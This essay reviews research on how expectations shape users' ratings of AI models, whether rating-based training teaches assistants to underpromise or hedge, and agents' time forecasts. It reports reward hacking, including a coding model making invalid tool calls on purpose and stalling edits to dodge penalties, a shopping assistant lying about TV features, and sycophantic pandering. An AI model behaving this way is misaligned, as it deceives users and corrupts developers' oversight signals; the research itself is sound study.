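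A third of the participants saw a page describing the model they were about to use. Another third saw the page of a stronger model, which oversold the one they would use. The rest saw the page of a weaker model, which undersold it.

Everyone then did the same three tasks in the same order, spending at least five minutes on each. First they tried to get the model to produce a picture that matched a target image. Next they wrote a human-sounding message applying for a job selling office furniture. Finally they made up funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task earned a $10 bonus.

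Participants filled in two questionnaires before the tasks and again afterwards. In one, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5, and in the other, they rated how intelligent and competent it seemed from 1 to 7. After each task, they also reported whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

### Ratings before and after use

| Group | Usefulness and ease, before use (1 to 5) | Intelligence, before use (1 to 7) | Change after use |
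|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 | Down |
| Accurate page | 4.05 | 5.33 | Slightly down |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 | Up |

Oversold users began with significantly higher ratings than undersold users on both scales. Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling, which cut the rating by 0.54 points compared with an accurate page. Overselling added only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Perhaps people assume that a chatbot is good unless they learn that it is old. The effect of the page did not depend significantly on how often people used chatbots.

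After the tasks, the two groups' ratings moved closer together, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close. The size of the remaining gap is unclear because the paper doesn't list each group's average final rating, and the appendix's chart of final ratings combines all 162 people. The statement in the paper's summary of findings that oversold users rated models "less favorably after" could mean that they ended with lower ratings than the undersold group, but more likely it compares them with their own earlier ratings. Still, the conclusion that underselling did not lead to higher final ratings depends on a brief statement without published figures to support it.

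The paper is also inconsistent about the first questionnaires. According to the procedure section, people filled them in before they saw the product page, but the results section attributes the initial gap between the groups to that page. Random assignment alone would produce a difference as large as the one in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand times, so people probably saw the page first and the procedure section has the order wrong. If the procedure section is right, the groups started with different opinions, and we can learn much less from the study about the effect of descriptions.

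### The final rating and the change in rating

The change in a rating is the final rating minus the first one. Underselling lowers the first rating, so it makes the change more positive even if it has no effect on the final rating. The table below uses the real first ratings for usefulness and invented final ones.

| Group | Before use | After use (invented) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 4.10 | −0.11 |
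| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.05 | +0.09 |

The undersold group's ratings changed more favorably, but its final rating was lower. If both groups had finished at exactly 4.10, the descriptions would have had no lasting effect on users' opinions, yet the undersold group would still have shown the better change (+0.14 versus −0.11).

Developers mostly collect final ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, without recording what users thought beforehand. A developer who relied on these ratings would see the oversold model ahead and wouldn't know that opinions of the undersold one had been rising. That rise might matter in other ways, for instance if people whose opinion has just improved are more likely to recommend a product, but Morabito and colleagues didn't measure this.

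Neither questionnaire asked people how satisfied they were. Questions about usefulness and intelligence are closer to measuring perceived performance, which lower expectations can reduce even while raising satisfaction. The study is therefore evidence of assimilation, but it does not show whether users were more satisfied when the model was undersold.

### Undersold users had better models

Researchers can't undersell the weakest model in a family or oversell the strongest. As a result, two thirds of the users whose model was undersold had a top model and the rest had a middle one, whereas two thirds of those whose model was oversold had the weakest. The two groups therefore differed in the model they used as well as in what they had read about it.

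This exaggerates how much underselling improved the change in opinion, because users whose model was undersold also tended to get better answers. Morabito and colleagues adjusted for the real model's strength and found that opinions still rose more the further the page undersold it. But that would happen anyway if the page had lowered the first rating, as the arithmetic above shows.

For the final rating, the imbalance works in the opposite direction. Applying the first section's formula for perceived performance to both groups gives

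final gap = k × (gap in expectation) − (1 − k) × (gap in true quality)

where the gap in expectation favors the oversold users and the gap in quality favors the undersold ones. If the final gap was still in favor of the oversold users, k must be above zero, and the effect of the description must have outweighed the real advantage of the stronger models. With equally good models, the oversold users' lead would presumably have been larger. So the flaw in the design actually strengthens the case that underselling lowered final opinions.

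The cleanest test would compare only the 54 people who used a middle-ranked model, because a different 18 of them saw each kind of page, but groups of 18 are too small for a precise answer.

GPT-5 scored the finished work, judging the phrases, for example, on how funny and original they were. Models that were actually stronger led to better messages and phrases, but they made no difference to the pictures because the same image generator drew all of them. How the model was described had no significant effect on quality in any task. The estimated quality was slightly higher when the model was oversold, and a study of this size can't rule out a modest effect.

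### What went with a change of opinion

People thought better of a model after using it if it had exceeded their expectations. The standardized effect was 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence, so when people scored one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher on whether the model met their expectations, their opinion of it improved by about half a standard deviation more. Whether the model met expectations accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how opinions changed.

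Growing confidence in doing the tasks with the chatbot had similar effects, at 0.47 and 0.36. The quality of the finished work had effects of −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

The first of these results is partly circular. Someone who reports that a model exceeded their expectations, and then rates it higher than before, is nearly giving the same answer twice. Morabito and colleagues reply that people answered the two questions at different times and on different scales, and that one was about a single task and the other about the model as a whole. They also treat confidence as an independent check, because it concerns the user rather than the model. But every confidence question mentions the chatbot, as in "I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot", so a person who liked the chatbot would probably score high on confidence too.

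The finding that quality didn't matter is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5's scores correlated at only .17 with the average human judgment of the messages, and at .16 for the phrases. The human judges didn't agree much with each other either (.28 and .23). With such a noisy measure, quality could appear unrelated to people's opinions even if it influenced them. The scores did pick up differences between the models, but a participant who laughed at a phrase that GPT-5 scored low still had a good reason to be pleased with the chatbot.

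The ratings after each task show that the descriptions had little effect on reported disappointment. In the table, 1 means the model fell short of expectations, 2 means it met them, and 3 means it exceeded them.

| Task | Oversold | Accurate page | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Job message | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Funny phrases | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |

Only the differences in the last row are statistically significant. Even there, undersold users may have been pleased partly because their stronger models wrote better phrases. Oversold users were no more disappointed than people who had read an accurate page. This undermines part of the paper's practical advice, that a model marketed honestly is more likely to exceed expectations than one marketed at the limit of its benchmark scores.

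Everyone did the phrases task last, which makes its larger effects hard to interpret. Morabito and colleagues suggest that the task was the most open-ended, so the result depended most on what the user contributed, or that the influence of the description may have grown over the session. The task was also freshest in people's minds when they filled in the final questionnaires, which could be why it predicted the change in perceived usefulness best, with an effect of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for the job message.

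People's behavior also differed most in the phrases task. Undersold users wrote longer messages that built on the model's suggestions, while oversold users sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. Morabito and colleagues think the oversold users kept asking for something the model couldn't deliver. But in *Trapped by Expectations*, people responded to disappointing answers with more detailed prompts. Perhaps the oversold users believed a top model needed little explanation.

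All of this happened in one session. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a month learns far more about it than someone who tries it on three short tasks, so the page's influence might fade. It might also persist, if people who think a model is weak never give it a difficult task.

### Why the travel bot came out differently

In the 2020 travel study, people who expected less gave higher ratings. Morabito and colleagues found otherwise, even though their undersold users had stronger models, which should have made underselling look more effective. Other differences between the studies might explain why the results differ.

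One possible explanation is the size of the manipulation. Khadpe and colleagues' descriptions moved predicted usability by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, while the product pages moved predicted usefulness by only 0.25. Assimilation may also need a believable description, as Anderson's study of pens suggested, and calling a capable travel assistant a toddler is much less believable than presenting one version of Claude as the previous one. But in that study, ratings reversed only for extravagant praise, not harsh criticism, which weakens this explanation.

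The services also differed in quality, and low expectations can't lead to much delight when the results are poor. The travel bot did its job well, but in Morabito and colleagues' study the pictures fell short of expectations in all three groups, and even people given an accurate page finished slightly less impressed than they began.

People may also have had more reason to keep believing the product page, because a benchmark score is still evidence about the model after twenty minutes of use, while "toddler" is a figure of speech that a traveler can forget after the first good answer. A person who can't tell whether an acronym is any good may sensibly give the score some weight. On this view, some of the remaining gap came from reasonable judgment based on limited information rather than a distortion of what people saw.

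The studies also measured different things. Khadpe and colleagues asked questions that reflect satisfaction more closely than questions about intelligence do. Both results could therefore hold for the same person, as they do in the first section's table when assimilation is weak.

The difference in questions seems the most promising explanation, because both studies could then be right. It would also be easy to test by showing people the same product pages and asking them at the end both how satisfied they were and whether they would use the model again.

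### Suggestions, word puzzles and games

Other experiments mostly support assimilation. In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) used short statements to raise or lower expectations before collecting ratings of suggestions, in two experiments with a total sample of 1,260. Both people and language models rated equally good suggestions higher when they had been led to expect more. Since the suggestions were equally good, this result avoids the problem of undersold users getting stronger models.

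Sun and colleagues also found that ratings became more distorted as the gap between expectation and actual quality grew. This is some evidence against the idea that a large enough gap turns assimilation into contrast, although its strength depends on how large their gaps were. The bias in language models matters to developers who use one model to grade another, since a flattering introduction could raise those grades as well.

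*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* reports an extreme case, in which the AI system didn't exist. Participants solved word puzzles, and the researchers told some of them that an AI system was watching them through their webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed in the system expected to do better but didn't make significantly fewer errors. In the second, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed system. They rated their performance higher with it, but there was again no significant difference in errors.

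An imaginary system can't visibly fail, which favors assimilation. None of the descriptions in the experiments promised poor results, so the experiments show that high expectations can raise people's opinions but don't directly test whether low expectations reduce them.

The paper also describes an experiment in which Michalco and colleagues showed players positive, neutral or negative ratings of a computer game before they played it. Positive ratings led players to rate the game higher if it lived up to them, but to judge it more harshly if they didn't enjoy it. This is the best evidence here that assimilation can turn into contrast when an experience plainly contradicts what people expected, but it concerns overselling a bad product rather than underselling a good one.

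*Trapped by Expectations* examined expectations that people already had. Its 450 participants first said which jobs they thought ChatGPT could do, then used it to help with a decision, such as ranking three home insulation materials. After each answer, they recorded whether it had met their expectations.

Past use of ChatGPT, search engines and voice assistants weakly predicted some of the initial expectations. For example, people who often used search engines expected slightly less of ChatGPT's summaries. The significant correlations were about .10 to .12 in size, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation.

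That study's correlation of .17 is between beating expectations and satisfaction at the end, whereas Morabito and colleagues' higher figures of 0.47 and 0.50 are for the change in people's opinions. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but this is the pattern one would expect if pleasant surprises mostly help people recover from a low starting opinion.

### Hiding the name or recording the expectation

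As a remedy, Morabito and colleagues suggest that anyone who collects ratings either hide which model is answering or ask people what they expect and record the reply alongside the rating.

*Label Effects* (2026) supports hiding the name. Its eye-tracking study found that people rely heavily on source labels, such as whether a human or an AI wrote a text, when they judge how much to trust it. Language models acting as judges also gave more attention (the internal weighting of different parts of a text) to the label than to the content.

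Hiding the name works best when one person compares two answers. In the first section's model, satisfaction with each answer depends on its quality Q and on the expectation E. If the person expects the same of answers A and B, the expectation cancels out of the difference:

S_A − S_B = (a + b)(1 − k)(Q_A − Q_B)

The better answer is rated higher whatever the person expected, as long as k is below 1. Strong assimilation only makes the difference harder to notice.

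Morabito and colleagues claim that the preference data behind public leaderboards measures expectation management at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because each participant used a single model and had seen a name for it. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare models and see their names only after voting. The criticism applies better to star ratings and satisfaction surveys, where users know which product they are rating.

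Morabito and colleagues point out that users may recognize a model from its output even when its name is hidden. An answer can also create an expectation of its own. If one reply opens with a warning that it is only a rough attempt, E differs between the two answers and doesn't cancel.

Recording expectations is more practical for a product whose name users already know. A developer could ask users a short question about their expectations before a task, then compare ratings among users who expected about the same. Asking about past chatbot use would be a poor substitute because past use only weakly predicted expectations in *Trapped by Expectations*.

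But the question could annoy people. In that study, participants couldn't send another prompt until they had rated the last answer, and paying customers might not accept this. The question could also change the rating, since Ofir and Simonson found that shoppers became more critical after stating what they expected. A developer could limit both problems by asking only a small random sample of users, then comparing their ratings with everyone else's to see how much the question changed the ratings.

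## Whether training on ratings teaches assistants to hedge or underpromise

If users rate the same work higher after a modest promise, training on their ratings could teach an assistant to make modest promises even if nobody asked it to. Whether this is likely depends on when users rate the work, what the developer compares, and which users remain to give ratings.

### What the tactic needs

Suppose someone asks an assistant to turn a messy spreadsheet into a household budget. The assistant can open with "I can do that well" or with "I may only manage part of this", and then do exactly the same work. The user rates the conversation at the end. Training can teach the modest opening only if four things hold:

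- The promise comes before the rating, and the rating counts as a reward for the promise as well as for the work.
- The assistant promises more in some conversations and less in others during training.
- Contrast outweighs assimilation, so users who expected less rate the same work higher.
- Users who hear a modest promise stay long enough to rate the result.

A stripped-down version of reinforcement learning shows how these fit together. Let p be the chance that the assistant makes a low promise, and let R_low and R_high be the average rewards that follow low and high promises. Each round of training then pushes the assistant toward low promises in proportion to

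p(1 − p)(R_low − R_high)

If the assistant never makes low promises, training can't reinforce them, even if they would raise ratings. If it makes them 1% of the time, the push from training is about 25 times weaker than if it makes them 50% of the time. Training favors low promises only if users rate the same result higher after a low promise than after a high one, and if the loss of discouraged users doesn't cancel that gain.

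The evidence on contrast is mixed. Users rated the travel bot higher after being promised less, but Morabito and colleagues found that people whose model was oversold still thought more of it after using it.

How much an assistant's promises vary depends partly on the training method. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) had each model write five replies to the same prompt and reinforced those that scored better than the others. They contrast this with an earlier method that collected 160 conversations, each from a different prompt, and trained on the ten best and ten worst. A kind of reply that a model gives 1% of the time will appear in about 5% of groups of five but in 80% of batches of 160, where it could rank among the ten best. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that comparing replies to the same prompt therefore keeps a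 model closer to what it already does. An assistant that rarely underpromises would be slower to learn the habit from these comparisons.

### Single replies and whole conversations

A person's choice between two replies to the same prompt leaves little room for underpromising, wherever in the conversation the promise falls.

If the assistant made its promise in an earlier message, both replies being compared follow the same promise, so the effect of expectations cancels out, as it does when the developer hides a model's name. Training then improves the later reply but doesn't change the promise.

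If the person compares the promises before seeing a budget, they will probably prefer "I can do that well" to "I may only manage part of this", because there is no result yet that could exceed the lower expectation.

An assistant can also make its promise and do the work in the same reply, for example by opening with a modest remark about the budget it has drafted. The remark might make the budget look better, but the rater can compare it with a second budget shown beside it, which is a much more useful standard than the remark. The rater may also see the remark as a flaw in the reply.

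A rating at the end of a long conversation covers everything the assistant wrote, including a promise it made nine messages earlier, and conversations with different promises end up with different scores. These scores are noisy because they also reflect the difficulty of the task and the user's mood. A small effect of the promise would show up only over many conversations, but a popular assistant has many.

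Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, found what looks like a contrast effect in end-of-conversation ratings. The two Google DeepMind researchers analyzed about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns, that users had rated on a five-point scale. They measured only how far apart successive messages were in meaning. Satisfaction was highest when a poor first reply led into a smooth conversation. It was lowest when a good first reply led into an erratic one, which they call the "Broken Promise" effect.

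Gooding and Grefenstette propose using such patterns as a reward. Their model, which used only distances and timings, picked the conversation with the higher rating in 68% of pairs, about as often as a language model that read the full transcript (70%). Combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. If a developer trained an assistant on that score, a deliberately weak first reply might raise it, but they didn't train one.

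The finding is also only indirect evidence about promises, because a "poor start" here means a first reply that was far in meaning from the user's first message. A sensible clarifying question might count as a poor start, and a glowing promise that repeats the user's request might count as a good one. The starts were not assigned at random, so the tasks that began badly may have differed in other ways. Taken on its own, a first reply that was too far from the user's message went with lower satisfaction, so a weak opening would be a risky strategy.

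### The users who leave

Low promises drive some users away, and what the assistant learns can depend on how the developer counts those users. With weak assimilation, the first section's model gives identical work a satisfaction of 2.4 after a high promise and 3.3 after a low one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of users stay after the high promise and 60% after the low one.

| Promise | Average rating | Users who stay | Value per starting user |
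|---|---|---|---|
| High (expectation of 8) | 2.4 | 95% | 2.28 |
| Low (expectation of 5) | 3.3 | 60% | 1.98 |

A developer who trains an assistant on the average submitted rating will teach it to promise less, while one who divides the sum of those ratings by the number of people who started a conversation will teach it to promise more. Under the second method, 69% of users would have to stay for a low promise to break even, and 76% for an accurate promise, which scores 3.0 in the model.

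The last column counts a user who leaves as zero, but some of these users may get decent help elsewhere. If each departing user finds help worth more than about 0.86 on the same scale, the low promise comes out ahead again. To a company, though, a user who gets good help from a competitor may well be worth nothing.

When assimilation is strong, the high promise leads to both more users and a higher average rating, 3.2 compared with 2.9 for the low promise.

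At least one deployed model has learned to exploit missing scores. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, on its users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file, and at first the developers discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples could not count against it.

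The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The same remedy works less well for users who leave, because a person who gets the right answer in the first reply and closes the window looks much like one who gave up. Scoring both as failures would teach the assistant to prolong conversations.

### Ratings that come too early

Contrast also works only if users can tell how good the work was before they rate it, and often they can't. Someone who asks which television to buy rates the advice before the television arrives, when a better promise just makes the advice sound better.

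Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models as shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's features. A larger language model played the customer, who couldn't see the table. It chose whether to buy and judged the service. The researchers separately scored the real value of each choice. Buying nothing scored 0, buying something unsuitable scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close it was to the cheapest suitable option.

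Training taught the assistant to overpromise when the simulated customers judged the service straight away. Their satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did.

In a second version, customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before giving their ratings. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions was 8K. In a study with real people, those who used the assistant trained this way also made better purchases and were more satisfied.

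Showing people the outcome removes the reward for exaggeration. It might also create a reward for understatement, but only if the user doesn't walk away first, as in the table above. A customer who is told that a television is mediocre should be delighted if they buy it and love it, but they may not buy it, and then there is no pleasant surprise to rate.

Many real ratings resemble the early ones in this experiment, because people click thumbs up or down right after reading a reply. When advice takes time to show results, these ratings favor high promises. The risk that an assistant learns to underpromise is greater for work the user can check immediately, such as the budget.

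### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

Most experiments on what ratings teach use simulated users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained its assistant on reactions from real users and then tested it on the public. The training used Love reactions, the paper's name for the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot.

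They chose hearts because hearting correlated with users coming back. When the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot will both heart its replies and return.

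Three reward models scored the assistant's replies during training:

- The Love model estimated the chance that a reply would get a heart. The researchers trained it on a million real examples. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so they raised the share of hearted replies in the training data to 10%.
- The helpfulness model learned from expert raters who had compared pairs of replies.
- The safety model learned from expert judgments about harmful requests.

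The researchers weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in every version of the assistant and varied only the weight on Love. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it toward the highest-scoring one. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
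|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37%, while the interval for the moderate version runs from under 1% to about 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

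The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions. The Love model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The researchers tried, with little success, to filter such cases out of its training data, and relied on the safety model to compensate.

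The assistant also learned to say goodbye. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. But the trained assistant also said goodbye when there had been no pleasant conversation. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with repeated goodbyes. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

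Meta measured hearts per reply, which couldn't have exposed the problem. A conversation with one heart in ten replies has a rate of 10%. If the assistant ends it after five replies and still gets the heart, the rate is 20%. As in the example of the high and low promises, the average improves while users may be getting less. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the farewells may increase reactions now but reduce engagement later.

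None of this is underpromising, and Meta's method was poorly suited to teaching it. The Love model scored one reply at a time, with up to ten earlier turns as context. If a modest promise in the second message led to a heart on the sixth, the sixth got the credit. The case does show that giving modest weight to real users' reactions can change an assistant's manner, including in ways nobody wanted. Here, the changes were toward warmth and quick endings.

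### Whether reward models favor hedged answers

The best-known early evidence suggests that training on ratings discourages hedging, though people sometimes blame it for assistants that hedge too much. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open-source reward model on questions about capital cities, with replies in about 30 common phrasings. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott".

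By the first section's formula for a reward model, a lead of 5.89 points means that a person would choose the plain statement over the hedged one about 99.7% of the time. People were far less consistent in the human judgments behind this reward model, where hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. The reward model therefore greatly exaggerated raters' dislike of hedges.

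Hedging about a well-known fact, such as the name of a capital city, makes a reply worse, so a low score for that hedge is weak evidence of how the same reward model would score honest doubt about a medical diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after training on human feedback. Before this training, the models hedged more often than they expressed certainty; afterward, certainty was more common. These models were from 2023, but later work found the same bias in newer reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took identical answers and added a line stating either high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the confident version higher, whether the answer was good or bad. Assistants also stated higher confidence in their own answers after training with human feedback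 than before it.

Leng and colleagues showed that developers can correct this. They trained a reward model further on pairs that taught it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school math problems, an assistant trained with the corrected model stated its confidence more accurately and got slightly more answers right. An assistant that hedges a lot may therefore have learned to do so from a developer's deliberate correction rather than from users' ratings.

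Reward models do favor answers that commit to less in one respect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them vaguer while keeping everything else as similar as possible. A specific answer might say that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". The researchers then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three human judges on 100 pairs of answers.

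On vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time, mostly because the models scored the vague answer higher where people chose the specific one. Commercial language models used as judges, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini from that period, also favored vague answers more than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalize them less in the data used to train reward models. Further training on examples in which the vague answer loses reduced the reward models' disagreement with people on vagueness by 22.8 percentage points.

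Vagueness is different from hedging, since a statement like "exercise supports health" is vague but expresses no doubt. The studies so far suggest that uncorrected reward models push assistants toward confident, vague answers that are hard to fault. This resembles underpromising in that the assistant commits to less, but the effect doesn't come from lowering users' expectations. Users like the vague answers less, and the reward model overestimates how much they like them.

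Further training can change these biases in reward models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a leading reward model that almost never preferred harmful advice and trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, such as medicine, with the harmful answer marked as better. Afterwards it preferred harmful advice in roughly nine out of ten new pairs across eight fields. They matched the two answers in each pair for length and hedging so that the model couldn't learn to go by those. If so little data can reverse a preference for safe advice, a batch of ratings from people who like cautious wording could presumably make a reward model favor hedges.

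### Refusing to answer

Refusing to answer is the most extreme way to commit to less. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each read an AI system's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. About half the answers were correct and half were false. For some groups, the system refused to answer two or four of the questions. Some refusals explained that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. The table shows how satisfied people were with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

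| Refusals | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps people accept an excuse once or twice and then start to doubt the system's ability.

Even a rare refusal with a good reason satisfied participants less than a false answer did. They could partly tell which answers were false, and rated them about 0.8 points lower for accuracy. But on average they were still roughly 1.5 points more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. An assistant trained only on these ratings would score higher by inventing an answer than by declining, even when the answer was certain to be wrong.

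The timing of the ratings also matters, because participants rated each reply immediately and had no reason to act on it. Suppose they had instead learned the truth first and given every false answer the lowest score, 1, while correct answers kept their score of about 3.8. Explaining a refusal would then make honesty the higher-scoring choice much more often. A refusal with a reason, at 1.91, would outscore a guess with less than about a one-in-three chance of being right, while a refusal without a reason, at 1.23, would do so only if that chance were below about one in twelve.

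The experiment also offers a small test of contrast, the idea that poor replies lower expectations and so raise the ratings of other answers. Refusals didn't raise satisfaction with either correct or false answers, which stayed about the same whether the system never refused, refused twice or refused four times. The overall average fell from 3.38 with no refusals to 3.21 with two explained ones, almost exactly the average of sixteen replies rated 3.38 and two rated 1.91.

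People didn't find a refusing system's answers more accurate either, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that users will reward an assistant for declining questions it can't answer well. But participants hadn't chosen the questions and had no stake in the answers. Someone relying on an assistant for a tax return might value a refusal more.

### A doubtful answer and a modest forecast

All this evidence concerns doubt, vagueness or refusal in the answer itself. It doesn't settle how training on ratings would affect low forecasts that the assistant makes before starting work.

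A hedge such as "I think the total is $4,210, but I may be wrong" makes the answer less useful, because the user now has to check the figure. "I may not be able to reconcile all of these accounts" is a forecast, made before the work is done. If the assistant then reconciles everything, the user gets a finished budget without caveats, and the forecast has at most worried them. A person could easily dislike the hedge and be pleased by the work that beat the forecast. An agent's estimate of how long a job will take is also a forecast of this kind.

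Training could therefore make an assistant hedge less but underpromise more. Comparisons of single replies would teach it to sound sure of its answers, while ratings of whole conversations might teach it to sound doubtful that it will succeed. A reward model that gives low scores to the phrase "I think it's" would not prevent this underpromising.

False hedges also lead users to make worse decisions. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which players decided whether to rely on an AI helper's answer or look it up. Players made the right choice 97% of the time when the helper's hedges were accurate, but only 66% of the time during an early stretch when it hedged on five correct answers. They recovered fully once the hedges became accurate, whereas players who had instead met false confidence reached only 86% in the later rounds. Each group had just 25 players, but the result suggests that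 users forgive needless doubt more readily than false certainty. If that is also true of forecasts, users might not penalize an assistant much in the long run for underpromising.

### What assistants have learned so far

No published study seems to have shown that training on ratings teaches an assistant to underpromise. The habits researchers have documented mostly please people more directly.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models on the predicted satisfaction of simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for bad ideas. One assistant told an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of smoking to stay thin that she'd "be a fool not to try". In another setting, models learned to echo each user's politics. Larger models pandered less when they played a therapist, but more in the other two settings. The models learned to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is seldom a low promise.

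Composer comes closest to learned caution. Part of its reward depended on how users responded to the edits it made to their code. It could lose reward for a bad edit but not for an edit it never made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but their reward never gave it a reason to stop asking, and without a fix the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

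Asking such a question let Composer avoid being judged, though to the user it can look a lot like modesty. Composer wasn't predicting a poor result, and its reward didn't depend on anyone's expectations. Training could make an assistant cautious for this simpler reason even if users never showed any contrast effect, so caution alone wouldn't prove that the assistant had learned to manage expectations.

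To test whether ratings teach an assistant to underpromise, a developer could have it forecast its success on tasks with a checkable result, and compare the forecasts with how often it succeeds, before and after training on end-of-conversation ratings. If the forecasts fell while the success rate stayed the same, that would be a warning sign. The developer could then train a second copy in the same way but hide its forecasts from the people giving the ratings. If only the copy with visible forecasts gave lower forecasts without succeeding less often, users' reactions to the forecasts would be the likely cause. If both copies did, the cause would have to be something else in the training.

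## AI agents' forecasts and reports of their own work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. People often give an agent a job and come back later, so they depend on its forecast beforehand and its report afterwards. An agent could lower expectations in either one, and agents do tend to predict that tasks will take them longer than they actually take.

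### Forecasts of how long a task will take

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from science questions to editing slides and rebuilding computer programs. They gave the agents the same tasks in separate sessions, with no time limit, and timed the work from outside, so an agent couldn't stretch out a job to match its own forecast.

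| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

An unbiased forecast would be too long about half the time. By that standard, Fable and Astra were somewhat cautious, roughly like the restaurant hostesses, whose quotes were too long for 70% of parties. Sol had the same median forecast as Fable and Astra, but its forecasts were too long more often, mainly because it finished sooner.

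An earlier test on rebuilding programs shows the same thing. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. GPT-5.5 worked about five times as fast, but its forecast was only about a quarter shorter.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found a larger bias on 68 short tasks that took 1 to 90 seconds, such as writing a function or summarizing a paragraph. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. But the median estimates from two small open models were too low, at 0.78 times the real duration for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B.

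### Why the time forecasts run long

A language model can't observe its own speed. Garikaparthi notes that generating the same 200 tokens of code (short pieces of text, often words) might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip and 20 on a home computer. The same time estimate can therefore be too long on fast hardware and too short on slow hardware. This may partly explain why the small models guessed too low, since Garikaparthi ran them locally rather than through a company's servers.

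Models are trained on a great deal of text about how long work takes people. GPT-5's median estimate of its own working time was 7.8 times too long at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the smaller error to the extra reasoning, which slowed the work and happened to bring it closer to a human pace.

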